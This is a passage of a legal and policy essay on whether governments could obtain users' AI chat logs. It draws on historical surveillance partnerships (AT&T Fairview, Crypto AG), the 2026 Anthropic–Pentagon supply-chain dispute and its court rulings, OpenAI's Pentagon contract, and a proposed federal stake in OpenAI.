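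Fairview, the NSA's program with AT&T, began in 1985, and the NSA spent $188.9 million on it in 2011. AT&T put surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its US internet hubs. In one document, NSA officials were reminded to be polite on visits because "this is a partnership, not a contractual relationship". But AT&T was also an NSA supplier, and in the year Fairview began it won a contract worth nearly $1 billion to provide the agency with computers and services. The timing alone does not show that the contract influenced AT&T's cooperation.

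According to a 2012 presentation among the 2015 documents, the NSA did not "typically" have direct access to the companies' hubs, and the companies often filtered the traffic before passing on what the government thought it could legally collect. This filtering limited what the NSA received, which casts some doubt on the suspicion that AT&T gave it everything, but it also meant that the company was searching its customers' messages on the government's instructions. A customer could argue that AT&T was therefore acting as a government agent, though secrecy made the facts very hard to prove.

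By 2013 Fairview was processing 60 million emails a day that foreigners abroad sent each other through American cables. Intelligence officials told the reporters that companies provided these emails voluntarily because domestic wiretapping law did not cover them. AT&T's spokesman said the company volunteered information to investigators only when someone's life was in danger. An AI lab might also volunteer Elif's chats, if the wiretap law's clause on foreign communications allows it.

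From 2003 to 2006, AT&T also gave the FBI "sneak peeks" at calling records for groups of hundreds of people without valid legal requests, according to congressional testimony by the FBI's general counsel. The SCA was already in force. Verizon told Congress that it had not provided similar information, so companies' choices made a difference even under the same statute.

### Hepting v. AT&T and the 2008 immunity

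Tash Hepting and other telephone customers sued AT&T in 2006, alleging that it had given the government access to nearly all the communications passing through its US facilities. Their suit became the lead case among 33 against telephone companies.

In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which created Section 702 and also protected the companies. The appeals court's opinion, available as FindLaw's *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*, sets out the terms. A court had to dismiss a suit over help to an intelligence agency if the attorney general certified one of five things:

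1. The surveillance court had ordered the help.
2. The company had received a national security letter or a written certification under the wiretap law.
3. The company had received a directive under certain surveillance laws, including Section 702.
4. The help was part of a counterterrorism programme that the president authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007. The company had also received a written request indicating that the president had authorised it and that someone had determined it was lawful.
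5. The company had not helped at all.

The fourth condition closely matches the NSA's 147 letters. It required a letter indicating that the programme was lawful, whether or not it was. The judge had to check that "substantial evidence" supported the attorney general's certification. If the attorney general classified the certification, the customers could not see it, and the judge could not reveal which condition applied.

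Attorney General Michael Mukasey certified that every company met at least one of the five conditions. A federal judge in California dismissed the suits in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity on 29 December 2011. Hepting's case therefore ended with no ruling on whether AT&T had broken the law and no official finding that it had taken part.

The Senate Intelligence Committee had argued that companies might refuse lawful requests in future if they had to defend such suits. The concern is fair, since a company ordered to keep a programme secret cannot easily explain itself in court. But some companies had refused to join this programme because they feared being sued, and the immunity rewarded those that had joined despite the risk. SHAMROCK also suggests that companies can continue to cooperate after exposure and lawsuits.

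The Ninth Circuit reasoned that customers could still sue the government. On the same day, it let one such case, *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, proceed, as Lawfare reported. AT&T customers alleged that the company had diverted internet traffic into secure rooms in San Francisco. In 2015 a judge dismissed key parts of the case after the government argued that discussing its surveillance would reveal state secrets.

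The fourth condition covers only programmes authorised between September 2001 and January 2007, so it would not protect an AI lab that helped with a new one. The second condition could protect the lab if the attorney general certified in writing that the law does not require a warrant or court order. Such a certification can also end a customer's lawsuit, whereas Forrestal could promise only that officials would not prosecute. However, the certification is part of wiretap law, and whether it would protect a lab that handed over stored chats is uncertain.

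### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, sold machines that encrypted messages. Its customers trusted it to keep their messages secret from foreign governments, but the United States and West Germany owned the company. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970 about the Crypto AG operation, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020).

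*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post article, draws on internal CIA and BND histories to describe how the agencies ran Crypto. From 1970 the CIA and the NSA, with their German partners, controlled nearly every part of the company, including hiring, design and sales targets. They weakened its machines so that they could break the codes. The CIA and the BND split the profits from sales to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

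Crypto didn't carry or store its customers' messages, so its owners never had to demand them from the company. The NSA could obtain the enciphered traffic elsewhere and read it because of the flaws in Crypto's machines. American rules on what a communications company may disclose would therefore have made little difference. A government that controlled an AI lab could weaken the lab's encryption or secretly keep chats that users believed were deleted.

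A company can work for an intelligence agency without most of its employees knowing. The CIA and Germany's BND secretly owned Crypto AG, but a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 had no idea that he was selling rigged equipment. The BND left the operation in the early 1990s because it feared exposure. The CIA bought its share and continued until 2018, when it sold the company's assets. The agencies had used Liechtenstein's secrecy laws to hide their ownership, which journalists revealed in February 2020.

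Two days later, a Swiss parliamentary committee, the GPDel, began an inquiry, according to the *Summary of the Crypto AG report* (2020). SecurityWeek reported the committee's finding that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and had benefited from the arrangement. Swissinfo quotes a committee member as saying that the intercepted messages had helped Switzerland during a hostage affair in Libya. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, did not learn of the arrangement until late 2019. GPDel (2020) also criticised the intelligence service for playing down the matter that year. In its reply, the Federal Council (2021) said that American and German intelligence had jointly owned Crypto.

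Switzerland could have supervised a company on its territory, and its spy service knew what the company was doing. But the service had a reason to keep quiet because it was using the information. A government that both regulates an AI lab and gets intelligence from it would have a similar conflict of interest.

### How much these cases say about AI labs

The officials behind SHAMROCK failed to change a law that stood in their way, but continued anyway. Congress tightened the rules after the programme had ended. After 2001, the president's lawyers argued that he could authorise surveillance without the court orders FISA required. The surveillance court and Congress later approved much of this surveillance, and Congress protected the companies from lawsuits. A likely reason for the difference is that SHAMROCK was over and embarrassing by 1975, while the later programme still had defenders who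 considered it vital to fighting terrorism.

The telegraph companies and AT&T could have refused officials' requests. Crypto's managers did not have that independence from the agencies that owned the company. A minority shareholder would normally have much less control than Crypto's owners did, but it might still have more influence over a company than an agency that can only ask.

These three cases became public through a congressional investigation, leaks and a former employee. If other companies turned down similar requests, there may be no record, so the cases can't show how often a close tie leads to surveillance. SHAMROCK also predates both FISA and the SCA. If the SCA covers chatbots, a lab that gave an agency all its users' chats in return for an oral promise would almost certainly violate the law. AT&T is a closer legal comparison because both laws were in force after 2001.

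A publicly known minority stake, such as the one proposed in OpenAI, is also very different from Crypto's hidden ownership. Users could take it into account when choosing an assistant, and other shareholders could object to what the government asked for. The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto's Western ties, so they never bought its machines. But users who know who owns a company may still not know about secret requests to it. AT&T's government contracts were publicly known, but its customers learned about the San Francisco room only when a retired technician described it.

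## The Pentagon's contracts with AI labs and its dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over what the military could do with Claude, and nobody is known to have asked for customers' chats. But it is the best recent evidence of how hard the government will push an AI lab it buys from. Unlike AT&T's work for the NSA, which customers learned about only years later, the dispute was public almost from the start, and the president announced Anthropic's punishment on social media. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether the government broke the law.

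### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department uses a separate version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than the public gets. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

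In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital, but he thought today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He objected to domestic surveillance because he thought the law had fallen behind the technology, so a promise to stay within the law did not rule out much.

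The Pentagon reasonably wanted the military, not a supplier, to choose among lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call in real time to ask for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

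### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the label implied that Claude was a danger to national security and using the Act implied that it was essential.

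The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but allowed a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

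The department's written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei more contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement and the added wording

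OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government acted against Anthropic. It said the agreement contained limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to those Anthropic had wanted. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the published terms let the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes" but prohibit unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information.

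The Pentagon could accept those limits because they mostly followed existing law. Anthropic wanted to forbid certain uses even if they were lawful. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater".

Users and OpenAI employees objected too, and according to early reports, people were deleting the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the usual rate. According to EFF, Sam Altman conceded that the first version had been "opportunistic and sloppy" and published additions to it. The new wording prohibits the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with the Fourth Amendment and other laws. Another clause says the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data it has bought. OpenAI also said the NSA could not use its tools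 without a new agreement.

EFF called these terms "weasel words". The government has long treated its collection of Americans' messages under foreign-intelligence programmes as incidental, so an agency could analyse those messages and deny that it was surveilling Americans intentionally. "Unconstrained" monitoring is just as vague, because almost any internal rule could count as a constraint. EFF is right about both words, but it underrates the clause on purchased data. That clause restricts the department more than a promise to obey the law would, because the practice it covers is otherwise largely legal.

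Enforcement is the bigger weakness. Dana isn't a party to the contract and probably could not sue over a breach. OpenAI could object if it found out, but the Pentagon, its customer, had just blacklisted OpenAI's main rival. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing the policies the contract relies on.

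### Two labels and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the government had labelled it under two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
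| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: label unlawful | 25 September 2026: label lawful, by 2–1 |
| Effect | Label set aside | Label still in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin had blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by acting from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them. The fear of sabotage had little support, since Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it and the government had stopped relying on the claim that it could. Michael's friendly email also made it hard to believe that he considered the company a saboteur. Lin noted that agencies had since discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

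The D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department will need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic shapes through training, so it could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the department considered lawful. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the department had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term.

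Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" implies deception because the statute uses it beside words such as "sabotage," and that openly enforcing a contract is not deceptive. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts can both be partly right about motive. Anthropic's refusal of the clause is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude. It doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from using Claude for tasks such as writing a caterer's menus. The D.C. Circuit did not uphold that wider boycott, and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252.

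Civil-liberties groups mostly supported Anthropic. EFF joined a libertarian think tank and others in FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), arguing that Anthropic's choices about what Claude will do are a form of expression. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology filed a brief for Anthropic in Washington, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, had called the D.C. Circuit's refusal in April to suspend the label a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

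On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). So at the start of December the label under the 2018 law remained in force, and the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The government was expected to fight the California ruling (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

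### Access to a model and access to its users' chats

Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models". A model is separate from its users' chat logs, so access to Claude does not include access to what people have told it. The Pentagon uses a model to analyse documents, images and messages that it already has. Dana's conversation about the invoices is in OpenAI's records of her account, and buying OpenAI's model does not give the Pentagon those records.

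If Dana let OpenAI train on her chats, there is a small chance that a model could reproduce parts of them, because models sometimes repeat text from their training data. But an investigator would have almost no hope of finding one bookkeeper's conversation this way, and could not easily tell whether the text was real or made up.

The military version of Claude is also separate from the public one. Anthropic delivers the model to the department or its contractor and cannot see what the department's staff type. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this undisputed. In Lin's account of the negotiations, the department asked for freedom to use Claude but never asked for customers' conversations.

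OpenAI's published contract language doesn't provide access to consumer chats either. It governs what the department may do with "the AI system". Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026) says the deal "permits the gathering of bulk data from users", but the wording OpenAI and EFF have quoted does not support that. Wolfie Christl, the researcher Citizen Lab cites, was warning about a different problem, that governments buy personal data and feed it into unreliable AI systems.

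Only parts of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon are public, so outsiders cannot rule out a secret clause requiring the company to hand over conversations. But if the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers chatbots, disclosures under such a clause would have to fit one of the Act's exceptions, and none exists for government customers. An "all lawful uses" clause could not make an unlawful disclosure lawful, because it only permits uses of the product.

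AI models make people's conversations more valuable to the government. A team of analysts would need months to read 10,000 long chats, while a model can summarise them in an afternoon and pick out everyone who sounded angry. If an agency had collected Dana's emails from Elif's account under Section 702, it could use a model to find that the same frightened bookkeeper appeared in several places. OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA would stop the agency from using OpenAI's model for this work, but not from using another company's.

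### Personal data the government can buy

Amodei's main example of how the law has fallen behind was the market for personal data. Apps and websites collect data on people's movements, browsing and contacts, which data brokers buy and resell. Government agencies can buy this data without a warrant. The Defense Department already buys location, social media and browsing data, according to FIRE et al.

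Suppose a broker's data from Dana's phone shows that she visited a criminal defence lawyer's office on Tuesday, read an article about whistleblowers that night, and spent Wednesday morning at a pharmacy. Each record means little on its own, and until recently someone would have had to be interested in Dana to put them together. An AI model can now do this for everyone in Ohio. Jain argues that buying huge amounts of data and using AI to analyse it can amount to mass surveillance, and that current law does not prohibit it.

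The practice may still be unconstitutional. Chatrie protects phone-location records, but the police in that case had compelled Google to produce them. The government can argue that it may buy what any advertiser can buy. Dana can reply that she never meant to share her movements with a broker, and that her expectation of privacy should not depend on whether the police pay for the data. The question remains open, and S. 3893, which would restrict such purchases, has not become law.

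The clause about purchased data in OpenAI's contract wouldn't close the gap, because it limits only what the Pentagon does with OpenAI's system. The Pentagon could still buy the data or analyse it with a different model without breaching the clause. OpenAI's exclusion of work under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers most CIA and NSA intelligence work, is similarly limited, because some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's work falls under Title 10, the military title, and can closely resemble Title 50 work.

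The SCA is a stronger barrier for chat logs, again assuming it covers chatbots. It also bans divulging content to brokers, so OpenAI could not lawfully sell Dana's questions to a data company for resale to the Pentagon. But a private buyer can still pass non-content records to an agency. The agency could then learn that Dana had a ChatGPT account and used it for two hours after seeing the lawyer, and so know where to send a warrant.

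Conversations can also leak outside the provider. Dana might install a browser extension that copies the text on her screen and sends it to the extension's developer. The SCA might not stop the developer from selling the text, because the developer probably does not provide a communication or computing service that the Act regulates. Wiretap law could stop the sale, unless she agreed to the copying when she clicked through the extension's terms. If a broker obtained the chat this way, an agency might be able to buy it without asking OpenAI or a judge.

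### When pressure becomes unlawful coercion

Officials are allowed to ask companies for things, even forcefully. The Supreme Court has set the constitutional limit on such requests in free speech cases.

In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A distributor stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court held that its threats amounted to unconstitutional censorship.

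In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's chief financial regulator had met executives of the insurer Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. An official violates the First Amendment if a reasonable person would understand her conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech, and an offer of leniency can count as such a threat. Judges consider what the official said, what power she had, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

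Murthy v. Missouri, decided a month later, shows how hard it can be to get a ruling on whether officials coerced a company. Two states and several social media users said federal officials had pressed platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts, and the plaintiffs could not show that particular officials had caused particular removals or were likely to cause more.

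Hegseth's ultimatum had nearly everything a court looks for in a threat. He had the power, set a deadline and named the penalties. But he was demanding a contract term, which made Anthropic's case harder because a buyer can normally stop dealing with a seller who refuses its terms. Lin addressed this problem by finding that officials had punished the company's public criticism. She cited Vullo to reject the argument that a dispute over business relationships involves no speech. The D.C. Circuit thought the contract term alone explained the decision it was reviewing.

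These cases protect Dana's chats only indirectly. If officials threatened OpenAI to get the conversations of people organising a protest, those users could argue that the government was punishing them for what they said. A free-speech claim would be much weaker if officials wanted evidence of invoice fraud, so Dana would have to argue under the Fourth Amendment that the pressure had turned OpenAI into a government agent. As a criminal defendant, she would avoid part of the problem in Murthy because prosecutors would be using a particular conversation against her, but she would still need evidence of what officials had said to the company.

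### A lab that needs the government's goodwill

If officials can delay or restrict the release of a lab's most capable models, they can hurt the lab even if it sells the government nothing. A delay of a few months can let a competitor take its customers, and officials may have good safety reasons for imposing one.

If an official reviewing OpenAI's next model asked the company to send the FBI more of its users' suspicious conversations, and said nothing about the model, this would probably be lawful persuasion. If she added that the review would go more smoothly with some cooperation, her offer would resemble the one in Vullo. A court would ask what the review had to do with users' chats, and there is no good answer. If her condition were instead that OpenAI keep logs longer, so that investigators could trace people who use the model to plan cyberattacks, it would be much harder to call a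 pretext because it is related to the risks of the release. But it would also leave more of everyone's conversations within reach of a warrant.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not clearly let the Pentagon label a lab for refusing to disclose its customers' chats. The majority worried that Anthropic might stop a product from working in the department's own systems, and refusing to hand over Dana's conversation would not do that. A lab's lawyers might still hesitate to rely on that distinction. Anthropic won in one court but remained blacklisted because of the other, and few companies would want to risk the same outcome to protect a user who might never hear about it.

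A lab waiting for approval can guess what would please the official and may volunteer help before anyone asks. A judge would then have no threat to examine, and the lab could truthfully say that it had acted for its own commercial reasons. The SCA is more useful to Dana here than the coercion cases, because its ban on disclosing content applies whatever the company's motive. However, it does not stop the lab from keeping Dana's chats for longer.

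Publicity helped Anthropic's case in California, where Lin treated its open criticism as protected speech and the officials' angry posts as evidence of retaliation. A company that quietly refused a request for chats would have less evidence to give a court. If the request were classified, the company might not be allowed to criticise it publicly, and officials would have no reason to post about it.

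## The proposed federal stake in OpenAI

The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer and could punish it, but owned none of it. In 2026 the Trump administration and OpenAI discussed a closer tie, in which the government would own some of OpenAI's shares. Nobody is known to have asked for chat logs as part of the deal, and a small block of ordinary shares would give the government no new right to them. Terms such as a seat on OpenAI's board or a veto over its security decisions could matter much more.

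### How the proposal developed

In 2025, Sam Altman offered the administration shares in OpenAI. According to Semafor, he had in mind a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, federal investment accounts for children. In April 2026, OpenAI published a version of the idea under the name "Public Wealth Fund".

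President Trump discussed the proposal on 5 June, telling reporters about a concept in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI would donate its shares. Trump also said that he had spoken to all the companies and would soon meet them at the White House, which surprised some of them. Four days later nobody had scheduled a meeting, and a person familiar with Anthropic's dealings with the government said the company had not entered "any conversations around equity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

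In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Under Altman's plan, every leading American AI developer would put the same share into a common fund. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). A week later, Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). No agreement had become public by early December.

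Senator Bernie Sanders wants a far larger public stake. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which was announced on 2 June and has not become law, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A public fund would receive the shares, along with voting rights and seats on company boards (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Altman met Sanders that week and told him he could not support 50%. Sanders considers the size essential because he wants the public to have decision-making power as well as dividends (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*).

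David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the Sanders plan as a step towards "corporate-government fusion" and a Chinese-style social credit system. He was the only prominent figure in the June debate to raise anything like surveillance. Most of the argument was about money, including why OpenAI would give so much of it away. Investors said in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. If they are right, Dana has some reason to worry, since a company willing to spend $42.6 billion on the government's goodwill may not want to lose that goodwill by fighting the government in court over her chats.

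### What the government got from Intel

This administration has already taken shares in other companies. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a July podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, counted 30 announced deals since January 2025. The largest was in August 2025, when the government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, using grants it had already promised the company.

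Intel's announcement described the holding as passive, "with no Board representation or other governance or information rights". The government agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also received a five-year option on another 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. These terms give the government less formal influence than a pension fund with the same number of shares, which could vote as it liked.

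Informally, the government has been a very active shareholder in Intel. Sebastian Mallaby, one of the podcast's hosts, cited a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. The Intel deal's restrictions on voting and information do not cover such calls.

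The government has more formal power over U.S. Steel, which Japan's Nippon Steel bought in June 2025. As a condition of approving the sale, the administration received a single "golden share". It lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or production abroad, and lets the government appoint one director. The government invested no money and gets no dividends.

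An OpenAI deal would have a weaker legal basis than Intel's. The Intel purchase used money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and OpenAI has no such grants to convert into shares. Federal agencies also generally need permission from Congress to accept gifts, so a deal would likely require an act of Congress, according to Axios. Even the Intel stake faces a lawsuit on the grounds that Congress had to authorise it. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would create a framework for such investments.

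### Would shares come with a right to the logs?

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware lets shareholders inspect a company's books only if they state a proper purpose related to their investment, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. In 2025 Delaware narrowed this right mostly to formal documents such as the charter, board minutes and annual financial statements. Customers' conversations are not among those documents, and looking for evidence of invoice fraud by Dana's employer is unrelated to the value of OpenAI's shares.

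Large investors often negotiate wider rights by contract. But if the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers chatbots, such a contract cannot override the Act's ban on divulging content, which has no exception for owners. Microsoft, which owns roughly 27% of OpenAI according to Fortune (2026), cannot demand Dana's chats as a shareholder either.

The government would be worse placed than Microsoft to obtain non-content data, because a provider may generally give such data to private parties but not to a "governmental entity". This rule would still apply if the Commerce Department received the data as a shareholder, because the definition depends on who receives the data, regardless of the reason for the request. A new federal fund would very probably be covered too. The criminal code's broad definition of "agency" includes some corporations that the government partly owns, and a fund that the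 government created and ran would be a much clearer case than a company in which it only held shares.

If OpenAI instead put the shares into individual Trump Accounts, which Axios mentions as one possibility, the owners would be private citizens. The government might then have no shareholder rights, unless officials kept the power to vote the shares. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) says it is unclear who would control a fund.

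### When does a company become part of the government?

The main Supreme Court case involved Amtrak, the national passenger railway. In the early 1990s the artist Michael Lebron wanted to rent an enormous illuminated billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a work criticising the Coors brewing family's support for right-wing causes. Amtrak refused because the work was political. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which restrains only the government, and Amtrak replied that it was a private company, as explicitly stated in the law that created it.

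In Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation (1995), the Court held by 8–1 that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes. Justice Antonin Scalia gave a test with three elements:

1. The government created the corporation by special law.
2. It did so to further governmental objectives.
3. It kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors.

Congress's statement that Amtrak was not a government agency could settle Amtrak's status under ordinary statutes, but not under the Constitution. Otherwise, Scalia wrote, the government could escape its constitutional duties by "simply resorting to the corporate form". Lebron lost anyway when his case returned to the appeals court, which found that Amtrak could lawfully keep political advertising off the display.

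The word "permanent" has been important in later cases. Scalia distinguished Amtrak from Conrail, a freight railway where government appointees held a majority of board seats only while the company owed large debts that the government had guaranteed. In Herron v. Fannie Mae (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington applied the same distinction to the mortgage company Fannie Mae. A federal agency had taken over all the powers of Fannie Mae's directors and shareholders in 2008, and the Treasury had the right to buy 79.9% of its common stock. The court still held that Fannie Mae was not a government actor because the takeover was meant to be temporary, even though it had already lasted almost nine years.

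OpenAI fails the first element under any version of the plan, because private founders created it. A court that applied the test literally would treat OpenAI as private even if the government owned most of it. Users have a better argument, based on Scalia's reason for the test. If the government cannot escape the Constitution by setting up a company, it should not be able to do so by buying one. This argument is fairly strong for a permanent takeover that Congress authorised for public purposes, but the Supreme Court has not adopted it.

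The Privacy Act of 1974, which regulates federal agencies' records about people, covers any "Government controlled corporation". Congress did not define the term or set an ownership percentage for it. The lawmakers who negotiated the wording said they did not mean to include companies that receive federal money but are neither federally chartered nor federally controlled. This implies that control could be enough without a charter, so an OpenAI under majority federal control might fall under the Act even if it failed the Lebron test. A 5% shareholder, however, does not control a company in any ordinary sense.

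Control of OpenAI also depends less on share numbers than at most companies. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who lead groups that campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, explain that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds a special share, called Class N stock. This share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define. The Foundation could sell its 26% of the ordinary equity and keep these powers. A government that owned half of the ordinary shares might therefore not control the board. It would gain control if the Class N share were transferred to it, even if it owned nothing else.

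The following table assumes that the SCA covers chatbots.

| | Passive 5% stake | Minority stake with a board seat, veto or information rights | Majority control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could newly see chats | Nobody | The government's director, if the board's work requires it | Officials running the company, within limits no court has set |
| Would the FBI still need a warrant for content? | Yes, as far as it does now | Yes, as far as it does now | Probably yes, but the company might not insist on one |
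| Duties added | Almost certainly none | None from the stake itself | Probably the Privacy Act; possibly the Fourth Amendment |

### A passive 5% stake

If a federal fund held 5% of OpenAI on the same terms as the government's Intel stake, an FBI agent who wanted Dana's conversation about the false invoices would still need a warrant under OpenAI's policy. The fund's shares would not substitute for one.

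A defence lawyer could argue that OpenAI itself is an "agency" under the broad definition, since a 5% stake is literally a "proprietary interest". But shares that the government holds only to pay dividends to the public seem a good example of the "custodial or incidental" interests that the definition excludes. Courts would also notice that the broad reading has the odd result of turning the many companies in which the government owns shares into federal agencies.

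The Fourth Amendment would bind OpenAI only if officials required or encouraged a particular search, whether or not the government owned shares. The stake might help a defendant show that officials could pressure OpenAI, but she would still need evidence that they had done so. If the government were a passive shareholder, that evidence would be harder to find, because OpenAI would have no board papers recording what the government wanted.

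### A minority stake with a board seat, a veto or information rights

A director can see much more than a shareholder. Delaware law lets directors examine a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. If the board were investigating why OpenAI had failed to report a user like Jesse Van Rootselaar, a director might properly read that user's chats. A director would have difficulty showing such a purpose for reading Dana's chats.

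The director's duty of confidentiality would protect users less than it seems to. In Kalisman v. Friedman (2013), a Delaware court said that when a director serves as a particular shareholder's representative, that shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. Investment funds rely on this rule to learn what their directors know. A government that appointed a director could claim the same right to board papers, including a memo on how the company planned to respond to a federal investigation. The SCA would still forbid passing on the chats themselves without an exception or legal process, because federal law overrides Delaware's. If the director were a serving official, showing her the chats might itself count as disclosing them to the government. The government's director at U.S. Steel has to be independent, which only reduces that problem.

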